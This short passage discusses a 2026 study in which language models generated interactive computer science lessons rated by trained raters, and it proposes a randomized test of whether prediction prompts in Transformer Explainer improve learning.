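Whether interactive lessons help people learn has become a more practical question now that language models can produce them cheaply. For *Evaluating Interactivity*, Wang, Wang and Wen (2026) generated 2,497 lessons on 127 computer science topics. Six people trained in computer science rated a sample of 166 for interactivity and teaching quality. The raters already knew the material, so their ratings can't show whether beginners would learn from the lessons.

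A better test would keep the display the same and change only the task. Everyone could use Transformer Explainer with the same prompts, but before seeing the model's list of next tokens, a random half would write down the three they thought most likely and predict how a higher temperature would change the list. If that group did better on a quiz a month later, adding a few prediction questions to an existing tool might be a better use of a designer's time than building another view of the model.
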